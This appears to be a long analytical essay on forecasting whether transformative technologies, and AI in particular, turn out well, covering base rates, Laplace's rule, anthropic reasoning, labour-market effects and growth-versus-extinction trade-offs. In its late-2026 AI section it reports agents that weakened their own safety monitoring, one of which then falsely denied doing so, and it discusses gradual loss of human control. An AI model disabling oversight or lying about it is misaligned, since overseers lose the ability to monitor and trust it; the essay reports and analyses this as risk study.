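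High-yield crops don't fit this pattern. They changed production in the most important industry of many poor countries, yet food supplies rose almost immediately in the areas that suited them, and the known harms mostly came later. Manheim could reply that these seeds gave nobody much power over anyone else, because public institutes bred them and gave them away, and farmers could save seed or share it with neighbours. That seems a good explanation, but it means that ownership mattered more than whether the technology affected production.

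Refrigerators are a problem for the other half of the rule. Manheim lists refrigeration among the technologies that were probably good from the start, and it did keep food safe. But early refrigerators used poisonous gases, which sometimes leaked and killed whole families. Around 1930 Thomas Midgley, the engineer who had also developed leaded petrol, replaced these gases with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were safe to breathe. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out.

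Refrigeration was still worth having, and manufacturers found other gases. But unlike Cutter's vaccine, which was faulty, the refrigerators caused harm while working as intended. Their direct benefit to each household was no guide to what the gas would do in the upper atmosphere.

One of Manheim's readers objected more generally that sanitation has set off the Malthusian mechanism in poor countries in modern times. Acemoglu and Johnson found some support for this in an earlier study of the medicines and insecticides that spread after 1940. Population grew most in the countries where life expectancy rose most, and the longer lives did not raise income per person. Other economists dispute the finding. Even if it's correct, the lower average income has to be weighed against the large benefit to the people whose lives were saved.

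The rule is therefore useful for identifying technologies that may be dangerous because they shift power, but it doesn't reliably show that a technology is safe. It's also hard to apply in advance. A smoker in 1920 would have said that cigarettes helped directly because they were pleasant and calming, and only later evidence would have put cigarettes in a different category.

### Why nobody can count the good ones

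The share of good technologies is an unreliable base rate because it depends on how finely one divides them. Of the seven technologies above, three are clearly good, which is 43%. If each of the 14 vaccines counts separately, 16 out of 20 are good, which is 80%. Leaded petrol raises the same difficulty, because one could count it as a separate invention or as a defect in the motor car.

There is also no agreed list of technologies to draw from. Patent records include many devices that nobody built, and lists of great inventions leave out most failures. In the 1920s shoe shops began using X-ray machines to check the fit of children's shoes, and some people drank radium water for their health. Few lists of great inventions include either, because people stopped using them. A count of technologies still in use will therefore look too favourable. A list drawn from the European Environment Agency's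 case histories, which include leaded petrol, would look too bad, because the editors were looking for hazards that people had ignored. The seven cases here have a similar problem, because researchers are more likely to measure a technology they already suspect of doing great good or great harm.

In a fairer test, researchers would fix the list of technologies before looking at the results. They could, for example, list every product that at least a tenth of American households began using between 1900 and 1950, then estimate the effects of a random sample. Even this list would include the car but not the lead in its fuel.

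Most inventions are much less important than any of these. A better tin opener saves its buyers a little trouble and does nobody much harm, so the single-technology claim is probably true of ordinary household goods. But that gives little support to the aggregate claim.

Adding up the effects avoids having to decide what counts as one invention, but it requires a common unit. Vaccines prevented 154 million deaths in fifty years, and tobacco caused about 100 million in a century. The gap is wider in years of life, because most of the people whom vaccines saved were small children, whereas smoking usually kills people in middle or old age. If each person killed by tobacco lost about 20 years, the total loss was 2 billion years, a fifth of the healthy life gained from vaccines. Neither deaths nor years of life can easily account for the harm of slavery.

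### Factory farming

All these totals leave out animals. In the 1920s farmers learned to add vitamin D to chicken feed, which let them keep birds indoors all year. Antibiotics later made crowding easier, and breeders produced faster-growing birds. At eight weeks, a typical meat chicken of 2005 weighed more than four times as much as a 1957 breed raised on the same feed. Many modern birds grow so heavy that they have trouble walking.

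Factory farming looks rather like high-yield crops if only people count, since it made a nutritious food cheap and had some side effects, such as antibiotic-resistant bacteria. But if chickens count too, it may be one of the most harmful technologies ever invented. Farmers now kill more than 70 billion chickens a year at about six weeks old, which amounts to roughly 8 billion years of chicken life annually. Vaccines have added about 200 million years of healthy human life annually since 1974. If most of these chickens' lives are bad, and a year of such a life is a fortieth as bad as a year of healthy human life is good, factory farming harms chickens about as much as vaccines benefit people.

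## What can be inferred from few cases, seen only by survivors

Even if historians agreed about the effects of every technology, a forecaster would still need a rule for getting from past cases to a probability for the next one. The best-known rule comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If s of n past cases were successes, the rule of succession puts the chance that the next will be a success at

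(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, explains the reasoning behind the rule. The forecaster treats each case like a toss of a coin with a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads, and starts by considering every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each success makes higher chances more credible, and each failure lower ones. The rule gives the average of the possible chances, weighted by how credible they have become. This equals the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real count, so with no cases the answer is one-half.

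The rule is meant for someone who knows nothing except the count of past cases. Laplace applied it to the sunrise. He took history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to 1. Critics ridiculed this, but as Zabell points out, Laplace immediately added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood the cause of days and seasons.

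### Two large cases or a thousand small ones

If farming and industry are the only past cases comparable to the next large change, the rule's result depends on how we score them.

| How one scores farming and industry | Successes | Chance that the next change is good |
|---|---|---|
| By long-run outcome | 2 of 2 | 3/4 |
| By the people alive at the time, if early farmers lost and industrial workers gained | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
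| By the people alive at the time, on the pessimists' reading | 0 of 2 | 1/4 |

Even the figure of 3/4 is very uncertain. After two successes, there is still one chance in eight that the underlying success rate is below one-half.

The starting assumption matters as much as the cases. An optimist might begin with nine imaginary successes and one imaginary failure, a prior of 90%. Two real successes would raise this to 11/12, or 92%, and two real failures would lower it only to 9/12, or 75%. Someone using Laplace's rule would reach the same 75% after seeing two successes.

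The number of cases is also a choice, because farming arose separately in several parts of the world. If we count ten origins of farming as ten cases and add industry, the long-run score gives 12/13, or 92%, and the pessimists' score gives 1/13, or 8%. Both answers look more certain than before only because we counted the cases differently.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, describe the same problem with periods of time. Seismologists have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. If they treat the decade as one trial, the rule gives a chance of 2/3 that the next decade will also be quiet, but if they treat each year as a trial, it gives 11/21, or 52%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that doesn't depend on the unit. After T years without an event, the chance of another t years without one is

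1 / (1 + t/T)

For the earthquake, this gives one-half. For human survival through the next century, it gives a 99.95% chance if we start counting 200,000 years ago, but only 44% if we start in 1945, when people first had nuclear weapons. The 44% isn't a serious forecast. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula does badly when the record is short and there are other reasons to expect a long wait, because it adds one imaginary event to the record. Eighty years is too short a record to outweigh that event.

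A larger count makes the estimate more precise. If 950 of 1,000 small inventions did more good than harm, the rule gives 951/1,002, or about 95%, and the range of plausible success rates is only about three percentage points wide. But this estimate applies to a new technology only if it is like the ones counted. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that the probability of a series of outcomes doesn't depend on their order. A forecaster who would worry more about a new reactor than a new tin opener doesn't think the cases are exchangeable.

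### When the good outcomes are frequent and the bad one is huge

A high chance of success may still not make a gamble worth taking. If a technology has a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 200, its expected value, meaning each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up, is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01

Under Laplace's rule, 98 successes in a row give a 99% chance that the next technology will succeed. If a failure would lose 200 times what a success gains, a forecaster would need 199 successes in a row to expect to break even. If a failure would lose a million times the gain, the forecaster would need almost a million. For any number of past successes, some possible loss is too large for the record alone to justify the risk.

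Rare gains can matter as much as rare losses. If one of the 99 chances of success brought 300 instead of 1, the expected value would rise to 1.98. Vaccines prevented so many deaths that a forecaster who allowed for rare disasters but not for rare triumphs would be too pessimistic. However, large gains can't make up for a loss that leaves nobody to enjoy them. If each of 100 technologies had a 1% chance of ending humanity, people would have only a 37% chance of surviving them all, however large the benefits.

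### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls people have drawn so far are white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, since other physicists would have discovered it too, and governments could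 hardly have confiscated all the glass. Sooner or later, extortionists or people seeking revenge would have destroyed cities.

Since no one knew in 1933 how hard a nuclear bomb would be to make, Bostrom concludes that "we have just been lucky" not to have drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The example shows that scientists can't always tell in advance how dangerous a discovery will be. But it doesn't show how likely it was that bombs would be easy to make, so it's weak evidence that any black balls remain.

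Our survival so far is also evidence about how common fatal inventions are. Suppose people have made 1,000 important inventions. If one in 100 were fatal, the chance of surviving them all would be about one in 23,000, so we can be fairly sure that fatal inventions haven't been that common. If one in 1,000 were fatal, the chance would be 37%, and if one in 10,000 were, it would be 90%. We therefore can't use the record to distinguish well between fatal inventions being rare and there being none.

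A run of harmless draws is even less informative about the whole urn. Suppose the urn holds 10,000 balls and a forecaster thinks it equally likely that none is black and that exactly one is. After 1,000 harmless draws, the forecaster should be only 53% confident that there is no black ball, up from 50%. The next draw is very probably safe either way, but the forecaster has learned almost nothing about whether emptying the urn would be safe.

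All this assumes that people draw at random, but they usually find the easier and weaker inventions first. Stone tools and ploughs came early because they needed little knowledge or energy. If the dangerous balls lie near the bottom, many safe draws from the top are weak evidence that later draws will be safe.

Whether a ball is black also depends on the condition of the civilisation that draws it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, states can't reliably cooperate, and at least a few people would be willing to destroy civilisation. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over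 a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. That seems right judging by the historical record alone, though someone who had studied particular technologies might be more confident.

### The anthropic shadow

Nobody could read a historical record that included human extinction, so every historian would find a past without it, however dangerous that past was.

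Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that for this reason people underestimate the risk of catastrophes. They consider an enormous volcanic eruption. Let P be the chance that one happens in a given period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Given that we exist, the chance that our past contains an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If the chance of an eruption (P) is 0.5 and the chance that people survive it (Q) is 0.1, then out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have an eruption, and 50 of those still have people afterwards. Adding the 500 that had no eruption gives 550 planets with people, and one in 11 of these has an eruption in its past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the true chance is 5.5 times what people would estimate from the record. If an event would certainly kill everyone, they think historical estimates of its probability deserve "no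 confidence".

This could matter for technology as well as for volcanoes. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays have caused more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Ćirković and colleagues reject this argument because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. They think evidence from beyond the Earth can help, such as the ages of other planets or explosions in distant galaxies.

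Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, even though we couldn't have had different evidence. Long survival is itself evidence that fatal events are rare. The calculation of 5.5 starts from a known chance of eruptions and works out what survivors would see, whereas a forecaster has to infer the chance from what survivors see.

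The difference is easier to see in an example with 100,000 safer planets and 100,000 dangerous ones, followed for 11 periods. In each period, the chance of an eruption is one in 11 on a safer planet and one in two on a dangerous one. Nine in ten eruptions are fatal.

| | Safer planets | Dangerous planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Still have people after 11 periods | 39,100 | 139 |
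| Of these, have exactly one eruption on record | 3,855 | 54 |

Among survivors on dangerous planets, 39% have exactly one eruption on record in 11 periods, compared with 10% of survivors on safer planets. Ćirković and colleagues describe this effect. But so few people survive on dangerous planets that someone with one eruption on record is about 72 times as likely to be on a safer planet as on a dangerous one. The two effects cancel, so the recorded frequency, one in 11, is the best estimate.

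Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from a safe distance. She could have observed our extinction, so no selection effect distorts her evidence, and she would reasonably conclude from our survival that fatal eruptions are rare. People on Earth know the same facts about eruptions, so it would be odd if they had to reach a different conclusion merely because they live here.

Thomas acknowledges that the reply depends on a disputed view about how to reason from one's own existence. But other views can lead to the same conclusion. The online post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* uses a rival theory, on which people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their world. It assigns equal starting probabilities to two versions of the Cold War, one that humanity had a 1% chance of surviving and one that it had a 90% chance of surviving. On this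 theory, people who have survived should favour the safer version by 90 to 1.

Thomas seems to have the better argument, at least for risks that stay constant. In some cases the disagreement makes little practical difference. A method designed to avoid the shadow gives an average of at least 2.5 billion years between physical disasters that would destroy all the planets in their region of space. Thomas's method, which counts survival as evidence, gives at least 4.5 billion.

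The abstract of *A Pin and a Balloon* accepts the anthropic shadow and finds that, in most cases, it has only a modest effect on how long we should expect the Earth to stay habitable. But it also argues that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts a balloon. If Thomas is right, our survival gives no special reason to expect such fragility, but it doesn't rule it out either, because people in the past never disturbed the climate enough to show how it would respond.

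For technology, the larger difficulty is that the danger has not stayed constant. Humanity's two hundred thousand years of survival provide good evidence about the risk from volcanoes and asteroids, but very little about the risk from inventions less than a century old, whether or not there is an anthropic shadow.

### Losses that some people survived to record

A more ordinary selection effect does distort the history of technology. Bostrom notes that the ships and weapons that let Europeans cross oceans could count as a black ball for many of the peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Those peoples did not invent the technology that destroyed their societies. A world average that compares living people with their own ancestors can leave these losses out. We can study these losses, unlike extinction, because other people survived to describe them, and a fair assessment of technology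 should include them.

Smaller disasters and near-misses are also informative, because most people survive them. Even by the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, the record is only slightly biased for disasters that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. If the true chance of such a disaster is 0.5, it is about 1.06 times the chance estimated from the record.

As with the nuclear false alarms, a count of near-misses is hard to interpret without knowing how close each one came to disaster. The count is most useful alongside a record of which safeguards failed and which held. An incident in which three of four safeguards failed is more worrying than one in which the first safeguard worked.

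Extrapolating from smaller disasters to extinction is much less reliable. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, an online analysis of deaths in war, produced estimates of the risk from astronomically low to about 5%, depending on which statistical distribution it fitted. It rejects the highest figure and gives more weight to the largest wars on record, which suggest a very low risk. But no war in the data came close to killing everyone, so the data can't show whether the pattern continues that far. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes more generally, in *Extinction of the human species*, that extinction would require events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened.

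### Cases that depend on one another

Laplace's rule treats each case as independent, but industry could not have developed without farming. Many smaller inventions also succeeded because of shared causes, such as good schools or a long peace. If those causes disappeared, many technologies might turn out badly at once.

Statisticians have a simple way to adjust for this. If every pair of n cases has the same correlation r, the cases contain about as much information as

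n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. A correlation of just 0.1 reduces 1,000 inventions to about ten. Nine and a half successes out of ten would give about 88% under Laplace's rule instead of 95%, with a much wider margin of error. Nobody knows the true correlation between technologies, but it is unlikely to be zero.

The order of the cases also matters, because later technologies arrived when governments had safety laws, statistical offices and scientists who could trace a harm to its source. Regulators dealt with faulty polio vaccine within weeks, and governments agreed to phase out CFCs 13 years after the first warning. Someone who averages these cases with the cotton gin may be too pessimistic about the next technology.

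But destructive power has also grown, and it can grow faster than institutions improve. Suppose the chance that a dangerous technology escapes control falls from 8% to 4% to 2% over three centuries, while the damage it would do rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. A historian who counted failures would see steady improvement, even though the expected loss rose from 0.8 to 4 to 20.

### Choosing a reference class

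Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the reference class problem affect not only frequency interpretations of probability but also others, including the view that a probability is a personal degree of belief. Someone who is 90% confident that a new technology will go well because earlier ones did still has to decide which earlier ones are similar enough to count.

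*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with thousands of customers can try several ways of grouping them and keep whichever predicts claims best. A forecaster studying one very large technological change can't test groupings this way.

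The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended estimating the probability of a single case from the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For technology, these two criteria conflict, because large changes are the narrower class but there are better statistics on small inventions.

| Reference class | Estimate | What has to be true for it to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Small inventions, if 950 of 1,000 did good | 95% | The new technology is about as powerful as a typical invention |
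| Farming and industry, by long-run outcome | 75% | Benefits to later generations are what matters, and there will be later generations |
| Farming and industry, by those alive at the time, on the pessimists' reading | 25% | Both changes really did harm most of those people, and modern institutions would not prevent a repeat |
| Technologies that could kill much of humanity | No extinction so far | The risk has stayed roughly constant, and the record is long enough to measure it |

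A forecaster should choose the reference class before scoring the cases, using features that people can see in advance and that plausibly affect the outcome. These include how much of the economy a technology would change, who would control it, and whether people could stop using it. The forecaster should also score past cases by the outcome being forecast. Someone who wants to know how the next thirty years will go for people now alive can't count farming as a success because of what it did for the first farmers' descendants ten thousand years later.

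By these standards, "all technologies" is a reasonable reference class for a new kitchen appliance but a poor one for a change as large as industrialization. Its main attraction is its many cases, but most of them are irrelevant to a change that large. Choosing only nuclear weapons and the cotton gin would be just as bad, because both are already known to be dangerous or harmful.

When two classes both seem relevant, a forecaster can average them. With a weight of 20% on small inventions and 80% on the two large changes, the estimate is 79% using the long-run score and 39% using the pessimists' score. Doubling the weight on small inventions raises these to 83% and 53%. The choice of whose welfare to count therefore affects the estimate more than doubling that weight does.

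None of these averages includes the risk of extinction, which needs a separate estimate. A forecaster has to base that estimate mostly on how the technology works, what it would take for someone to misuse it or lose control of it, and which defences exist. Such estimates are often very uncertain, but Laplace's remark about the sun applies to them too, because someone who understands the cause of an event can predict it much better than someone who has only counted how often it has happened.

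## What the record says about transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as farming or industry did. People who forecast its effects from history usually compare it with earlier technologies such as electricity, with the farming and industrial revolutions, or with the arrival of a new and more capable species, and each comparison leads to a different prior.

### Electricity, computing and AI

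A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use and build on. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, counts about half a dozen in modern times, including electricity, fossil fuels, motorised machinery, telecommunications and computing. It argues that their effects were overwhelmingly positive despite pollution and accidents, and that people can manage AI's risks much as they managed the risks of these earlier technologies, by adjusting rules as they learn.

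If all five of these technologies count as successes, Laplace's rule gives a 6/7 (86%) chance that the next one will be good. That count is generous, because nobody yet knows how much damage climate change will do. ITIF also supports the comparison by tracing AI's main ideas back to the 1930s, but old ideas can have sudden effects. Physicists had studied radioactivity for almost fifty years before 1945, when the atomic bomb changed war within days.

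The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even electricity and the internet as "normal", so a normal technology can transform society. They reject the idea of AI as akin to a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations can change than by what AI can do. They also think that institutions need serious reform and that too few people are working on society's resilience to AI's risks. They treat AI's resemblance to electricity mainly as a reason to expect time to adapt, with no guarantee that people will use that time well.

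In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. An online reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually and AI could still be unlike past technologies. That seems right, since an epidemic also spreads gradually at first.

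### Manheim's forecast

Manheim accepts that AI is a normal technology, but in the sense that farming, industrialisation and public health were normal. Since he thinks farming and industry harmed most of the people they first affected, he expects AI to do harm before it does good. If enthusiasts for transforming humanity through technology agree that superintelligent AI has brought at least a moderately good future by 2040, he offers odds of 2 to 1 that there will also be widespread agreement that AI was clearly net negative for some time along the way.

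Odds of 2 to 1 mean a 67% chance of a bad period first if AI turns out well, so the forecast is not an estimate of whether it will. Someone who accepts these odds and gives a good outcome a 50% chance should put 33% on a good future after a bad period, 17% on a good future without one, and 50% on everything else. The forecast would come true even if AI were clearly harmful for only a few weeks and beneficial for the rest of the transition. Manheim says he isn't very confident, and that AI might improve so fast that its benefits outpace the disruption.

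He also guesses how long the bad period might last. By his count, the one after farming began lasted 10,000 years and the one after industrialization lasted about 100, so dividing by 100 again gives one year. Two cases can't establish a trend, and the skeletal evidence makes the 10,000 years doubtful. He notes that the severity of the harm matters as well as its length, because a nuclear war or an engineered plague could happen within a year.

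Manheim doesn't find AI's benefits so far very reassuring. Farming first brought more food, and industry first brought jobs and cheap goods, but in his view the serious harm from both came later.

### A more capable agent

No earlier technology could make plans to pursue goals, or take over the work of inventing the next technology. If these are the features of transformative AI that matter most, history has no comparable case. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of one-half that the technology will benefit people, which only reflects ignorance.

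The closest comparison is probably the rise of humans, which went badly for many other large animals. But those animals had no part in designing us, whereas developers train AI systems and can test them before release. The comparison shows that a more capable agent can be dangerous, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, thinks AI resembles nuclear weapons in its risks, the Industrial Revolution in its effects on work, and earlier computing in how it spreads. Makrehchi argues that "history offers no examples of true singularities", because institutions eventually absorbed every past shock. He expects AI's typical effects to be governable but thinks its worst effects may not be.

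Its list of absorbed shocks includes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. European states absorbed this shock, but it destroyed many societies in the Americas.

### Is this a disagreement about history?

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people disagree about AI's future largely because they disagree about how technology changes over time. They ask why some people expect AI to transform society while others doubt it, not whether it will do good or harm. In their view, people's expectations depend on whether they think intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead they think anyone can sensibly predict, and whether they expect innovation to speed up, continue steadily or stall.

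Their best example is a dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil thinks that each technology's growth eventually levels off, but that new ones replace it so quickly that progress as a whole is exponential. Modis thinks progress as a whole is partway up a single S-shaped curve and will level off too.

Early data can't show whether growth will stay exponential or level off. Suppose something starts at 1 and doubles every year. After five years it reaches 32, while an S-curve with the same initial growth and a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 31. After ten years the exponential reaches 1,024 and the S-curve about 506. Anyone choosing between the curves in year five has to rely on a general view of history, and forecasts based on such views have a poor record in both directions. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production and predicted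 that progress would become almost infinitely fast by 2025. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

Fisher and Severini seem right about forecasts for the distant future, but evidence about what AI can do is more relevant to the next few years. They cite Acemoglu's argument that AI trained on human behaviour will not outperform people, but later events have refuted it in some fields.

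### What AI could do by late 2026

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its AI system Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

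AI can also do part of the work of AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts chose experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. This is evidence about one step in a self-improvement loop, since a separate coding agent ran the experiments and people set the tasks.

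AI agents have also acted in ways their developers did not intend. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. Earlier machines such as steam engines could be dangerous, but they could not disable their own safety equipment or lie about it. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

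Makrehchi proposes tests for whether AI still fits the pattern of earlier technologies. One is whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. Another is whether labour markets and laws can adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. The research results bring AI closer to breaking the pattern on the first test, but there is little sign yet that it is doing so on the second.

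### Will employers still need people?

Past technologies benefited people who didn't own the machines partly because employers still needed workers. When machines took over spinning, people found work in weaving, and later in railways and offices. AI that could do most work could also do most of the new jobs.

The economist Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that AI will take time to transform the economy, because production depends on its "weak links", the tasks that machines can't yet do. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 90 of them almost instantaneous. The project still takes ten hours of human work. That work is now the only bottleneck, so people's time becomes very valuable and their pay might rise steeply. But if AI later learns to do those ten hours of work for a dollar an hour, no employer will pay a person much more than that. Rising wages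 while people are still needed would therefore be poor evidence about wages once AI can do all the work.

For this reason, Jones expects AI to have only modest effects on growth for the next decade or two, even if its abilities improve very quickly, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Narayanan similarly argues that no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different.

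American data from late 2026 may look like the beginning of such a change. The International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026) reports that employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, and that 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026) reports that output per hour rose 2.1% from a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years.

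These figures say little about AI, for several reasons:

- If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, firms would need far fewer hours for the same output, and output per hour should have jumped.
- Labour's share was already falling long before modern AI, and it also depends on profits and rents in industries that hardly use AI.
- Companies are spending heavily on data centres. This raises the profits of chipmakers, whether or not AI replaces anyone.
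- A smaller share can still mean higher pay. If national income grows by 4% while labour's share falls from 50.4% to 49.6%, total pay rises by about 2.3%.

Ordinary productivity growth isn't evidence that AI will have little effect, since electricity took decades to raise productivity much. Crafts's findings on industrial wages are also little help in predicting AI's effects, because they come from an economy in which machines spread slowly.

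### Bargaining power without work

Workers who strike can win higher pay because their employer loses money until they return. If AI could do their work, a strike would cost the employer little.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this reasoning to society as a whole. The paper argues that companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work and make decisions. As AI takes over these roles, this reason weakens. For example, a government funded mostly by a few AI companies would have less need to please ordinary taxpayers, as is already true of some governments that rely on oil revenue. AI could also produce most of what people read and watch, and so influence what they ask of their government. Each change would make the others harder to resist, and people could permanently lose control without any AI system seizing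 power. The paper counts this as an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic thinks power is more likely to become concentrated among a few people than to pass to AI systems. The critic argues that companies run by AI would still have shareholders, who would collect the profits and decide how to spend them. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it gives people who own no shares little reason to expect to keep theirs.

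Another critic doubts that people could lose control if each AI system reliably did what its user wanted, because users could ask what was about to go wrong and how to stop it. A third commenter replies that people may not want to know, and an obedient system would respect that preference. Companies could also fail to coordinate. An AI adviser could correctly tell each one that it would gain by replacing its staff, even if they would all be worse off once nobody could afford their products.

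Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised opposition. The history of industry supports this, since workers broke machines, formed unions and campaigned for the vote. But many of those workers had leverage because employers still needed them. Jedlička also doesn't expect opposition to guarantee a good result, and thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause serious conflict before the AI exists.

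### Votes and time

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, responds to the fear that AI will disempower people by arguing that they will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The right to vote doesn't depend on having a job, and pensioners already show that people can live well without working if the law protects their income. In a democracy with a large AI industry, voters could tax its profits and share out the revenue, though the owners would have money to campaign against this, as Farrell warns.

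Votes are much less useful to people in other countries. The clothing industry helped triple incomes in Bangladesh because foreign buyers wanted Bangladeshi workers' labour. If AI and robots could make clothes more cheaply elsewhere, those workers could not vote to tax the American or Chinese companies that owned the technology.

People also need time to correct mistakes. Governments took 13 years from the first warning about CFCs to agree to phase them out, and 96 years passed between a hearing on leaded petrol and the last country's ban. According to Kapoor and colleagues, many heads of AI companies predict that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years. If a century of change took ten years, 130 years' worth of change at the old pace would happen in the 13 years it took to agree on CFCs.

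Kapoor and his co-authors doubt that society will change so fast, because organisations adapt slowly. Slower change would give people time to deal with lost jobs, but not necessarily with attacks. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner. An economy has to improve nearly all its weak links to grow much faster, whereas someone using AI to attack a financial system needs to break only one.

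AI that could do most work would most weaken two of these protections, employers' need for workers and workers' bargaining power. The right to vote could survive, and may matter most if people use it while employers still need workers. The time they would have depends on how fast AI spreads, a main point of disagreement between Narayanan and people who expect a sudden break.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

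Jones has also asked how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In the simpler model of Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, society uses AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a yearly risk δ that everyone dies. Expected welfare is proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption today and u is the welfare a person gets from consumption. The first part is the chance of survival, which falls with every year of use, and the second is the welfare of the survivors, which rises. Using AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

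v(c) < g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If AI raises growth to 10% a year at a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, and society should start using it. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable to them relative to more consumption. They should stop when v reaches 10.

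How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Society should then use AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and there is a one in three chance that everyone has died. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, and society shouldn't start at all for either value of γ. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

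A second model treats the risk as a single gamble at the start and asks for the largest risk worth taking.

| How fast consumption loses value | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | 10% growth, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling, so even unlimited consumption adds little. On Jones's figures, an average American already has six-sevenths of the welfare that unlimited wealth could provide. Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the extra years can directly offset a risk of losing years to extinction.

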